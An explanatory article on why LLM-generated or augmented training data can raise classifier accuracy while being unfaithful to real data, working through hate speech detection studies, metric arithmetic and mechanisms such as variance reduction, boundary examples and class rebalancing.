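# Faithfulness of synthetic training data when augmentation raises classifier accuracy

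## Synthetic training data, faithfulness and accuracy

Synthetic training data are examples that a model or program produced, rather than examples collected from the world. Developers use them to train classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as social media posts into fixed classes such as "hateful" and "not hateful". Real examples may be scarce, private or expensive to label, and a large language model (LLM) can write substitutes cheaply. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) adopts a definition from a report for the Royal Society, which says that synthetic data come from a purpose-built model or algorithm and serve a data science task.

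Synthetic examples can raise a classifier's accuracy on real inputs even when they lack the distinguishing features of real examples. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether the synthetic data resemble real data, whether the classifier is more accurate, and whether it is more accurate for the right reasons. These checks matter most where real examples are hardest to find, as with many kinds of harmful text and unwanted behaviour by AI systems.

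In augmentation, the developer adds synthetic or altered examples to real training data. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) started with as few as 165 real patents on assistive technology, labeled from a set of 64 labels. In one version, an LLM paraphrased each patent. In another, it wrote a new technical text based on a combination of labels and three sample patents. In replacement, the developer trains on synthetic data alone. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had an LLM write 10,000 student course reviews, trained classifiers on them to detect which aspects of a course a review discusses, and tested the classifiers on real student feedback.

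### The parts of faithfulness

Let x be an input, such as the text of a post, and y its label. Real data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of text and label. Synthetic data follow another distribution, Q(x, y). Faithfulness is the closeness of Q to P. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, call synthetic data unfaithful when the two distributions differ. Since they practically always differ somewhere, the useful question is where they differ. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) likewise says that anyone who measures fidelity has to define which aspects of the original data the synthetic data should preserve.

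For a classifier, the natural starting point is the factorisation

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

P(x) describes which texts occur as inputs and how often. Veselovsky and colleagues give an example of a common failure, in which generated tweets are much better written than real ones and cover fewer topics.

The term P(y | x) describes the distribution of labels given the inputs. A generated example preserves its label if the label the developer gave it is correct for the text. Labels can be wrong because developers usually choose the label first and then generate a text to fit it. Aperstein and Apartsin drew aspects and sentiments at random and then asked an LLM for a matching review, so a record might list a complaint that does not appear in the review. When a second LLM audited the corpus, the declared labels matched the text at a mean rate of only 0.58. The audit is approximate, since its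 judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Wrong labels also set a limit that more data cannot lift. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, studied real texts with LLM-written labels, so that P(x) stayed intact and only the label rule changed. With P̂ for the rule that the trained classifier ends up with, they split its expected error roughly into two terms:

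error ≈ KL(P ‖ Q) + E[KL(Q ‖ P̂)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another, and all three distributions are of labels given inputs. More training data can shrink the second term, the gap between the LLM's labelling habits and the classifier's. It leaves the first untouched, so the classifier settles on the LLM's systematic mistakes. If the LLM writes the texts as well, errors in P(x) come on top.

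Another part is P(x | y), the distribution of features within each class, such as what hateful posts look like. When asked for sarcasm, the LLM that Veselovsky and colleagues used tended to write sentences that open with "Oh" or "Wow", while people are also sarcastic through understatement, satire or rhetorical questions. Each generated sentence may be sarcastic, and therefore correctly labeled, even though the sentences together misrepresent the class. P(x | y) is not mathematically independent of the other parts, since P(x | y) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(y), but it is worth checking separately because an LLM prompted with a label generates samples from exactly this kind of distribution.

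The last part is the representation of subgroups. Averages over the whole dataset can look right while a small group inside it is missing or distorted. Cofone and colleagues discuss a hiring algorithm that Amazon trained on résumés from earlier, mostly male applicants. It marked down résumés that revealed the applicant was a woman. Those résumés were collected rather than synthetic, but a generator fitted to them would reproduce the underrepresentation of women. Filling such a gap from an LLM's general knowledge is also risky. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, cite work warning that the result may be "caricatures" of minority groups.

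"Faithful" has two other common uses in the field that do not apply here. A summary is faithful to a source document if the document supports everything the summary says, and an explanation of a model is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its output.

### Utility and its measures

Utility is how well a classifier trained on the data performs on real test data. Kulynych and colleagues write the aim of augmentation as an inequality,

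L(θ_aug) < L(θ_base),

where L is the error on the real data the classifier will meet in use, θ_base is the model trained without the synthetic examples and θ_aug the model trained with them. Nothing in the inequality mentions resemblance, and they state outright that augmentation data need not replicate the original dataset. Utility also belongs to a task more than to a dataset. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) points out that a generic statistical distance can measure fidelity, while the same data may be useful for one purpose and useless for another. The synthetic patents are a case in point: they improved classification, but adding them to a search collection worsened a standard measure of ranking quality by 25 to 37%.

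Classifiers trained on synthetic data have to be tested on real data. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) assumed the easiest case, in which real and synthetic data share the same label rule and differ only in their inputs. For 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs, they deliberately constructed a worst-case classifier that erred on at most 0.5% of the synthetic images and on 99.25% of the real ones. Among normally trained models, those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones too. The construction nevertheless proves that no score computed on synthetic data alone can guarantee performance on real data that the generator failed to cover.

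Real test data can come from the same source as the real training data (a same-distribution test) or from a different source (a shifted test). In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) run both tests for sentiment classification, using the original test set of SST-5, a collection of sentences from film reviews, as the same-distribution test and Yelp reviews as the shifted test. A gain on one test may not carry over to the other. Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital whose diagnostic model improves in internal validation, but the improvement may vanish or reverse when the hospital deploys the model among different patients.

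The usual scores start from a confusion matrix, a count of right and wrong decisions by class. Take an invented test set of 1,000 real posts, of which 100 are hateful:

| | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 40 | 60 |
| Not hateful | 20 | 880 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here 920 in 1,000, or 92%. That is only two points above the 90% that a classifier would reach by never flagging anything. For the hateful class, precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) is 40/60, or 0.67, and recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags) is 40/100, or 0.40. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.50. The F1 score for the other class is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the classifier that never flags anything.

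When classes are unbalanced, a drop in performance can look much larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy. On a dataset of offensive and hateful tweets, Lu and Smith found that replacing human labels with labels from a 7-billion-parameter LLM lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 83.9% and macro-F1 from 75.2 to 56.5 out of 100. Macro-F1 fell further because most of the damage was in the rarer classes.

Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Accuracy and F1 depend on that threshold, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of posts with a score near 0.8 are hateful. A classifier can rank posts perfectly and still be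 badly calibrated, for instance if all its scores are too high.

### When faithfulness and accuracy come apart

Faithful synthetic data can raise a classifier's accuracy or leave it unchanged. A generator fitted only to the training set adds no new information, and Kulynych and colleagues report that augmentation with such a generator has at best modestly outperformed repeating examples from the rare class.

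It is unsurprising when unfaithful data fail to help a classifier, but such data can be hard to recognise. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) proposes that modern image generators make each picture more realistic but the set less varied. Every image may then look like a photograph even though the collection matches P poorly. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data with formal privacy guarantees, notes that data may look good but train a poor classifier, and that the opposite also happens.

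That opposite, unfaithful data with raised accuracy, is the subject here. Machine paraphrases of hate speech that improved a classifier while altering the features of the posts are one example. Others come from quite different fields:

- *CheXGenBench* (2025), a benchmark for generated chest X-rays, found that adding them to real ones helped classifiers largely regardless of how faithful they were. For outlining structures in the image pixel by pixel, low-fidelity X-rays did substantial harm.
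- *MisSynth* (2025) reports better detection of logical fallacies after training on synthetic examples whose class proportions were far off. One fallacy made up 7.44% of the synthetic set and 27.53% of the test set.
- With only 165 real patents, Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that synthetic sets lying further from the real data gave larger gains, with a correlation of +0.95, which they put down to the sheer volume of added text. With 1,409 real patents the correlation turned round to −0.73.

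### What a higher score leaves open

When augmentation raises a classifier's score on a real test, we hope it is because the classifier now relies more on a core feature, a property that makes an example belong to its class in the real world. *DDB* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that must sort celebrity photographs into blond and not blond. Hair colour is the core feature. Most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so gender and hair length also predict the label, although neither determines whether someone is blond.

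Such a property, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, is called a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for cases where a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The distinction matters because a dataset can contain a misleading correlation that a given classifier ignores.

A score can also rise because the added data effectively lowers the threshold. Suppose the classifier in the table was trained on 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and the developer adds 125 copies of the hateful posts. The training set now has 2.25 times as many hateful examples, so by Bayes' rule a classifier that fits the new proportions multiplies the odds of "hateful" by 2.25 for every post. A post that used to score 0.31 now scores 0.50 and reaches the threshold. If the classifier then flags 50 more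 posts in the test set, 20 of them hateful, macro-F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.76, even though the classifier has learned nothing new about hate speech.

In this example accuracy falls to 91%, because a threshold of 0.5 was already the best one for accuracy if the original classifier was well calibrated. If its scores had been too low, accuracy would have risen as well. AUROC would have stayed the same in either case, because the order of the posts does not change. For this reason, Aperstein and Apartsin report AUROC alongside F1 and use it to argue that their classifier's modest F1 reflects thresholds and noisy labels more than poor ranking.

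Some published gains in classifier performance come partly from better class balance. *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data* (2026) trained income classifiers on generated personal records and tested them on real ones. F1 for the high-income class rose from 0.056 with the baseline generator to 0.25 with the best one, a gain the paper links to class balance. High earners made up 14.7% of the baseline records, 22.2% of the best generator's records and 23.6% of the real ones. Balance explains only part of the gain, because an intermediate version that also had 14.7% high earners reached an F1 of 0.16.

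In the patent experiment, augmentation raised micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before computing F1, from 0.120 to 0.702. Yousefiramandi and Cooney then repeated the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the augmented one, and got 0.678 with no synthetic texts. A better estimate of the gain from the LLM's writing is therefore about 0.02, rather than the 0.58 suggested by the first comparison alone.

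A new shortcut is harder to rule out than a moved threshold or a larger training set, because it can also improve the ranking and therefore AUROC. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy task of telling stars from moons. A classifier could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position in the image, which matched the category in both the training and test images. All three rules pass a test on images from the same distribution, and a standard neural network learned position.

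A shortcut can raise a score on real data only if it works in the real test set. A stock phrase that only the LLM uses cannot raise the score. But suppose that nearly all the synthetic hateful posts name a minority group, and that hateful posts in the real test set name one more often than harmless posts do. A classifier that relies on the name will then score higher, but it will also flag people who describe being insulted. This mistake would show up in a test on posts from a platform where the group's own members do much of the writing, but not in a test on posts from a platform with the same correlation between group names and hate.

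## A hate speech study in which accuracy rose and the features changed

In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had LLMs paraphrase a whole training set of social media posts and trained classifiers on the result. Two annotators then read 3,500 texts to see what the paraphrasing had changed. The classifiers did much better on text from new sources, although many of the paraphrases labeled hateful in their training data were no longer hateful.

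### The experiment and its scores

The real posts come from Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus of 35,242 English comments from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. About 26% count as hateful, based on the average of several annotators' judgments. Casula and colleagues used 30,132 posts for training. They gave each post to three LLMs (Llama-2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct) with only an instruction to paraphrase it, and they gave each paraphrase the label of its original. They discarded malformed outputs and near-copies, which left between 28,289 and 29,351 paraphrases per LLM. They then trained RoBERTa Large, a 355-million-parameter language model often used as a classifier, on the real posts, the paraphrases, or both.

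The same-distribution test consists of 3,524 held-out posts from the corpus. One of the two shifted tests, the Multi-Domain Agreement dataset, contains 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election. Its labels mark offensive content, a broader category than hate speech.

The other shifted test is HateCheck, a 2021 suite of 3,727 examples that test for known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers. Its creators wrote the examples by hand from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", with the slot filled by women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. HateCheck therefore tests whether a classifier recognises particular forms of hate, and its examples are not a sample of what people post.

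The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Same source | Tweets on three topics | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 paraphrases | 0.769 | 0.675 | 0.603 |
| Mistral paraphrases | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Real posts + Llama-2 paraphrases | 0.809 | 0.583 | 0.558 |
| Real posts + Mistral paraphrases | 0.812 | 0.587 | 0.609 |
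| Real posts + Mixtral paraphrases | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.619 |

Replacement lowered the classifier's score by 4 to 6 points on data from the same source, but raised it by 17 to 18 points on the tweets and 22 to 28 on HateCheck. Augmentation left the same-source score unchanged and kept roughly half of the gain on the tweets and most of the gain on HateCheck. Two smaller classifiers showed broadly the same pattern.

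### What the paraphrases lost

For the first check, the annotators judged whether a person or an LLM had written each of 500 texts, of which 125 were real and 375 generated. They were right 88% of the time. They did not know the proportions, but answering "LLM" every time would have scored 75%, so the separate rates for real and generated texts are more informative. The annotators recognised about 90% of the generated texts, which implies that they recognised about 83% of the real ones. Convoluted syntax and odd politeness gave many paraphrases away, such as one that turned a crude demand to stop into "kindly halt this conduct". Both annotators knew LLM-written text well, and untrained readers might have done worse.

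Among 3,000 further paraphrases, only 1 to 2% had faulty grammar and 4 to 5% made no sense as statements about the world. Llama-2 refused to rewrite the post, or described it instead, in 14% of its outputs, compared with 11% for Mistral and 5% for Mixtral.

The results for labels were much worse. The annotators relabeled the 3,000 paraphrases, half from hateful posts and half from harmless ones, under the corpus's own guidelines. Almost half received a different label from the original post, and most of those changes were from hateful to not hateful. The rate would be lower in the training data, where only 26% of the posts were hateful. For example, if 80% of hateful posts and 15% of harmless ones changed label, the rate would be 48% in the balanced sample and 32% in the training data.

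A few changes went in the opposite direction, often because the LLM had turned sarcasm about prejudice into a sincere statement of it. Casula and colleagues attribute some of the remaining changes to disagreement between annotators. The share due to disagreement is unknown because the same two people did not also relabel the original posts.

Over a third of the examples lost their reference to an identity group. References to gender, race and sexuality were lost most often, and those to religion and disability less often. More than half of the posts about several identities mentioned only one or none afterward.

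Casula and colleagues also ranked words by how strongly they are associated with the hateful class. In the real posts, slurs and swearwords dominate the list for nearly every target group. In the paraphrases, the top ten contains no slurs and instead includes words such as "individuals", "woman", "homosexual" and "foolish". The Llama-2 list also includes "language", "offensive", "derogatory" and "respectful". Those words probably come from refusals containing objections to the post. Refusals kept the label "hateful" like any other output, so a classifier could learn to treat calls for respect as a sign of hate.

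The researchers suspect that safety training makes LLMs soften hateful text. Safety training may not be the only cause, because the two Mistral models came without official moderation mechanisms and softened the posts nearly as much.

### How few hateful paraphrases survived filtering

Developers often try to repair labels with a filter. Here, a classifier trained on the real posts labeled every paraphrase again, and Casula and colleagues discarded those on which it disagreed with the inherited label. The sizes of the datasets before and after show how much hateful text this removed:

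| LLM | Labeled hateful before | Labeled hateful after | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | about 7,400 of 28,289 | about 400 of 20,187 (2%) | 5% |
| Mistral | about 7,600 of 29,344 | about 900 of 22,483 (4%) | 12% |
| Mixtral | about 7,600 of 29,351 | about 670 of 22,370 (3%) | 9% |

Classifiers trained on these filtered sets alone still scored 0.802 to 0.808 on the same source, close to the 0.811 from real posts. The gain almost disappeared on the shifted tests, where these classifiers scored 0.525 to 0.539 on the tweets and 0.346 to 0.371 on HateCheck. The HateCheck scores were slightly below that of the classifier trained on real posts.

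One likely reason is that the filter made the new classifier a copy of the old one. The filter kept only examples whose labels matched the old classifier's predictions, so the new classifier learned the old one's decisions, including its systematic errors. The scores are consistent with this, since the two classifiers perform about equally well on all three tests. It would also explain why so few hateful examples were enough, because the ones that remained still had the signs of hate that the old classifier had learned from real posts.

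### Why the scores on new sources rose

Casula and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiments do not distinguish between them. The LLMs may have added lexical variety, so the classifier was trained on more ways of saying the same thing. Or the paraphrases may have replaced one set of shortcuts with another. Researchers often collect hate speech by searching for keywords, and classifiers trained on that data then rely on those keywords. A classifier trained on paraphrases cannot rely on them, but it may pick up less predictable shortcuts.

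Another hypothesis is that if thousands of mild texts are wrongly labeled "hateful", the classifier may learn to flag mild texts in general. That would hurt performance on the original corpus, where most posts are harmless, but it could help on a test where hateful cases are common and the old classifier missed most of them.

The published scores allow a partial check. Write TP for hateful posts flagged, TN for harmless posts left alone, and E for all errors, each as a share of the test set. The F1 scores of the two classes are then

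F1(hateful) = 2TP / (2TP + E) and F1(not hateful) = 2TN / (2TN + E).

Casula and colleagues report the first score and macro-F1, which are enough to calculate the second score. The two scores and the share of hateful posts determine the confusion matrix. The share is assumed to be 26%, as in the whole corpus. Rounding makes the results uncertain by a point or two.

| Training data | Same-source posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
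|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 25% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 40% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral paraphrases, filtered | 26% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Real posts + Mixtral paraphrases | 28% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The classifier trained on unfiltered paraphrases flagged far more posts, catching more hateful ones but also raising many more false alarms. Its plain accuracy on the same source fell from about 86% to about 78%. The results for Llama-2 and Mistral are similar, with 36 to 37% of posts flagged.

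Whether flagging more would help on HateCheck depends on the suite's class balance, which Casula and colleagues do not report, but their scores narrow it down. Let p be the share of hateful cases. A classifier that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of (1 − p)/(2 − p), and one that flags everything has p/(1 + p). Any classifier that does at least as well as random flagging scores no lower than the smaller of the two. RoBERTa Base, one of the smaller classifiers, scored 0.314 after training on real posts, so unless it did worse than random flagging, p is above 0.54 or below 0.46.

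A low p would mean the classifier flagged most of the harmless cases, which seems unlikely. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on 1,000 posts from the same corpus, and its F1 for hateful HateCheck cases was 0.10 to 0.25, depending on the group. A classifier that flagged nearly everything would usually score higher on the hateful class. Most HateCheck cases are therefore probably hateful, though this is inferred from scores rather than counted.

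More flagging cannot fully explain the higher HateCheck scores. Flagging posts at random gives an expected macro-F1 of at most about 0.5, whatever the flagging rate or class balance. The classifiers trained on unfiltered paraphrases scored 0.603 to 0.665 on HateCheck, so they must distinguish hateful from harmless cases to some extent. Adding Mixtral paraphrases to the real posts also raised the HateCheck score from 0.386 to 0.619, while the share of same-source posts flagged rose by only about 3 percentage points.

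Part of the explanation may be that HateCheck's templates use neutral group names, as Casula and Tonelli note, whereas hateful posts in the corpus often use slurs. A classifier that relies on slurs will miss "I hate" followed by a neutral name. Paraphrasing removed the slurs and left hostile statements about "women" or "immigrants", which look more like HateCheck's sentences. If this is right, the paraphrases became less faithful to the corpus and more like the test. This explanation would not account for the gain on the tweets, which do not come from templates. The broader label may matter there, since a classifier that flags milder text comes closer to detecting offensive content.

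The filter's effect is compatible with all of these explanations. It removed both harmless paraphrases wrongly labelled "hateful" and hateful ones whose mild wording the old classifier did not recognise. Removing either group could have produced the gain.

Two comparisons would settle most of the question. One would compare AUROC on the shifted tests. If the classifier trained on real posts has nearly the same AUROC as the one trained on paraphrases, lowering its threshold would have produced most of the gain without synthetic data. The other would train a classifier on the same paraphrases with labels corrected by hand, keeping 26% of the examples hateful. If the gain remains, wrong labels did not cause it.

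### Earlier generators changed the text in other ways

Three years earlier, synthetic posts had raised scores while changing the vocabulary in the opposite direction. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) used GPT-2, an early LLM without safety training. For each of five hate speech datasets, they trained one copy on the hateful posts and another on the harmless ones, then used both to generate new posts from scratch. A classifier discarded about two thirds of the supposedly hateful output. They then added up to 240,000 synthetic posts, half of them hateful, to real datasets in which 11 to 40% of posts were hateful.

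Hateful words that appeared a few times in the real posts appeared many times in the synthetic ones, along with new words such as "barbarians" and "deranged". Wullach and colleagues credit this richer vocabulary for the better scores. With 240,000 synthetic posts, F1 for the hateful class rose by an average of 3 to 13%, depending on the classifier, when the training and test posts came from the same source, and by 7 to 32% when they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth.

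When the test data came from the same source as the training data, most of the gain came from recall. Some of the gains on data from other sources seem to reflect little more than extra flagging. In one test, a classifier trained on the other four datasets was run on a collection of tweets, 40% of them hateful. Augmentation raised its F1 from 0.29 to 0.62, but while recall rose from 0.18 to 0.93, precision fell from 0.76 to 0.47. These figures imply that it flagged 9% of the tweets before augmentation and 80% after. Flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of 0.57. Other gains are more convincing, such as one on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, where augmentation raised a classifier's precision from 0.69 to 0.81 with no loss of recall.

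Casula and Tonelli tested more directly whether realism matters. They started with 1,000 real posts and added around 30,000 synthetic ones in most settings. They used four small language models in 16 settings, varying how they trained or prompted the model and whether they named a target group. Annotators judged how many of the texts a person could plausibly have written. In one setting they found none, yet the resulting classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.798, the highest of the 16, compared with 0.773 from real posts alone. The setting with the most realistic texts, at 86%, reached only 0.774, but only about 300 of its hateful examples had passed the filter, compared with 15,000 in the other setting. Across all 16 settings, the correlation between realism and macro-F1 was about −0.16, close to zero.

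Simple edits did as well as any of the language models. Swapping, inserting and deleting words or replacing them with synonyms gave a macro-F1 of 0.799, and combining these edits with the best generator gave 0.805. On HateCheck, the edits alone raised F1 for hateful cases from 0.10–0.25 to 0.40–0.64, depending on the group. The edits introduced no LLM phrasing and did not soften the posts, but half of the added examples were hateful, which may have led the classifier to flag more posts. Casula and Tonelli also trained on repeated copies of the real posts, but this baseline kept the original class proportions, and they give no HateCheck scores for it. Repeating the hateful posts until they made up half of the data would have shown how much of the gain came from class balance.

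### What newer generators change

The LLMs in these studies are now old, and later work has dealt with some of their faults. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, to write short monologues, each about one of 34 identity groups and in the voice of a described character. Some of the 2,285 characters came from a general collection, and others came from an LLM's descriptions of who had likely written hateful posts on the forum 4chan.

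The main fix was to have six automated judges label each text instead of taking its label from the prompt. A text counted as hateful only if at least four judges agreed that it was. In a check on 400 texts, the majority vote of three human annotators matched this label 87% of the time.

Newer LLMs also often don't produce hate speech, even when asked for negative views of a group. The judges classified only 13.9% of the 791,283 usable texts as hateful, with rates ranging from 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 18.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the prompts asked for positive views, so the rate among texts from the negative prompts could have been as high as about 28%. Negative views need not be hateful, and a developer who labeled every negative monologue "hateful" would have mislabeled most of them.

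The texts were also harder to recognise as synthetic. Annotators took 59% of them for human writing and correctly identified 77.5% of real posts. Their overall accuracy was 59%, compared with 88% in the paraphrase study, though the two studies differed in their annotators, kinds of text and proportions of real posts. Natural-sounding monologues can still be unfaithful, for instance in length, vocabulary or choice of target.

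Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on a balanced set of 67,452 of these texts and tested them on four benchmarks, three made up of human-written posts and one, HateBenchSet, made up of LLM-written texts covering the same 34 groups. For four classifiers already trained on hate speech data, further training on the synthetic texts raised F1 by an average of 8.3 points on HateBenchSet. On the three human-written benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.5 points, and five of the twelve scores fell. Much of the reported improvement for these classifiers may therefore come from the similarity between the synthetic training texts and the LLM-written benchmark.

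General-purpose LLMs turned into classifiers gained more on human writing. Llama 3.1 8B improved by an average of almost 8 points on the human-written benchmarks. This gain is measured against the same model before any training on the task, so it includes whatever the model would have learned from ordinary labeled posts.

*PersonaHate* has no results on HateCheck, but one of its experiments bears on the lexical variety explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the same classifier on two sets of 10,000 texts about five groups, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. A single LLM wrote the first set, and all eight LLMs contributed to the second. The classifier trained on the second set scored 2.0, 4.6 and 8.3 points higher on the human-written benchmarks. More varied training text can evidently raise scores on real posts even when the number of examples and the class balance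 stay the same.

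## Why unrealistic training data can raise accuracy

The hate speech experiments could not show why paraphrases that had lost much of their hatefulness made better training data for new sources. At least six mechanisms can produce such a gain. Several may operate in the same experiment, but changes to the setup affect them differently, so a developer can often tell them apart with a few extra training runs.

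### Lower variance

A classifier trained on few real examples depends heavily on which examples were sampled. Synthetic data can make it more stable while pulling it towards a somewhat wrong answer. This trade-off is easiest to see in the estimate of a single average.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate θ, the mean of some quantity in the real world. The average of the real sample, r, has no systematic error but has variance v. The average of a very large, independent synthetic sample, s, has negligible variance but is off by a fixed bias b. The researcher combines them, giving the synthetic average a weight α:

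estimate = (1 − α)r + αs

expected squared error = (1 − α)²v + α²b².

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best weight, α = v/(v + b²). With that weight the error is

v · b²/(v + b²).

The fraction b²/(v + b²) is below 1 however large b is, so the error is below v, the error of the real data alone. With v = 1 and b = 2, the best weight is 0.2 and the error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, compared with 4 for the synthetic average by itself.

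In this example, any weight α above 0.4 gives a larger error than discarding the synthetic data, and at α = 0.5 the error is 1.25. The researcher can't calculate the best weight directly because b is unknown.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive the same result for n real and m synthetic points in d dimensions. The formula keeps its form, with v = d/n and with b² replaced by the squared distance between the two true means plus d/m. They trace the guaranteed improvement to Stein's paradox, a classic result in statistics. When someone estimates three or more means at once, pulling the sample averages towards an arbitrary fixed point by the right amount lowers the total expected squared error, wherever the true means lie. The real data show roughly how far to pull. In the best-known version, the James–Stein estimator, the weight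 on the fixed point is

(d − 2)v/‖r − s‖²,

where v is now the variance of each average and ‖r − s‖² is the squared distance between the sample averages and the point. A distant point gets a small weight and does little harm. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of any one mean may get worse.

Developers who pool the two datasets lose this protection, because the weight is then m/(n + m), which approaches 1 as they generate more data. Jain and colleagues tested this with IMDB film reviews as the real data and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the substitute. Pooling could make the classifier worse as the number of substitute reviews grew. A weighted mixture did better than either source alone, and a validation set of real reviews was enough to choose a nearly optimal weight.

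They also report gains from data unrelated to the task. In a simulated regression, the true coefficients of the real data and of the substitute data were vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and adding the substitute data still lowered the error. A well-chosen penalty on large coefficients should have done at least as well without any extra data, but the experiment used almost no such penalty. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, which is at a squared distance of 1 from the real coefficients, while the substitute data pull it towards their own coefficients, which are at a squared distance of 2.

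If augmentation raises accuracy by lowering variance, the gain shrinks as the real dataset grows, because more real data also lowers variance. Classifiers trained on different samples of the real data should also agree with each other more often after augmentation, and stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on complicated models) should reproduce part of the gain.

### Examples near the class boundary

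Examples near the boundary between two classes do more to determine its position than typical examples. If real examples are rare near the boundary, a generator that copies the real distribution produces few of them.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) developed this into a formal argument in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator against a second network that tries to recognise the generator's output. In the version they studied, the second network is also the classifier. It learns to assign unlabeled real examples to one of K ordinary classes and generated examples to an extra class.

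If the generator is perfect, real and generated examples lie in the same places in the same proportions. The extra task of telling them apart then gives the classifier no reason to move the boundaries between the ordinary classes. Dai and colleagues prove that a classifier that has learned only from the labeled examples can satisfy the training objective equally well. A useful generator has to be "bad" in the specific sense that it places examples in the empty regions between the classes.

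Suppose each post is described by a single number, with harmless posts between 0 and 2 and hateful ones between 3 and 4. The developer has one labeled example of each, at 0.2 and 3.2. A boundary halfway between them, at 1.7, misclassifies every harmless post from 1.7 to 2. If the developer adds generated examples in the gap between 2 and 3, the classifier has to give both classes low scores there while still giving one class a high score for the unlabeled posts on either side. The boundary between the classes then naturally falls in the gap.

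The argument does not directly apply to posts that an LLM writes under the label "hateful". In the GAN, unlabeled real examples show where the gap is, and the generated examples are not labeled as an ordinary class. *PromptMix* (2023) is a closer equivalent for text. Sahu, Vechtomova and colleagues asked an LLM for texts that blend two classes, then had an LLM relabel them because texts so close to the boundary easily end up on the wrong side.

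If synthetic examples near the decision boundary cause the improvement, most of it should occur on real test examples that the old classifier scored close to its threshold. Removing the synthetic examples nearest the boundary should also reduce accuracy more than removing the same number at random. If the improvement comes from lower variance instead, there should be no such difference.

### Changed class balance or decision threshold

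Developers often generate examples only for the rare class. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, describe this as sampling from the distribution of one class in place of the whole population, so the augmented data misstate the class proportions on purpose. Their standard example is SMOTE, a 2002 method for numerical data. It takes a rare example x, picks one of its nearest neighbours x′ from the same class, and creates a new example at a random point on the line between them:

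x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The results can be unrealistic. Interpolating between a patient with no children and a patient with one may produce a patient with 0.4 children. The new points also cluster too tightly. If x and x′ were independent draws from the class, the points between them would have only two thirds of the class's variance.

SMOTE often raises recall and F1, but researchers disagree about whether the interpolated examples cause the gain. *To SMOTE, or Not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) found that balancing the classes helped weak classifiers but did not improve the predictions of strong ones. *The Harm of Class Imbalance Corrections for Risk Prediction Models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested logistic regression in simulations and on ovarian cancer diagnosis. Neither SMOTE nor repeating the rare cases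 raised AUROC. Both improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but so did moving the threshold of the uncorrected model.

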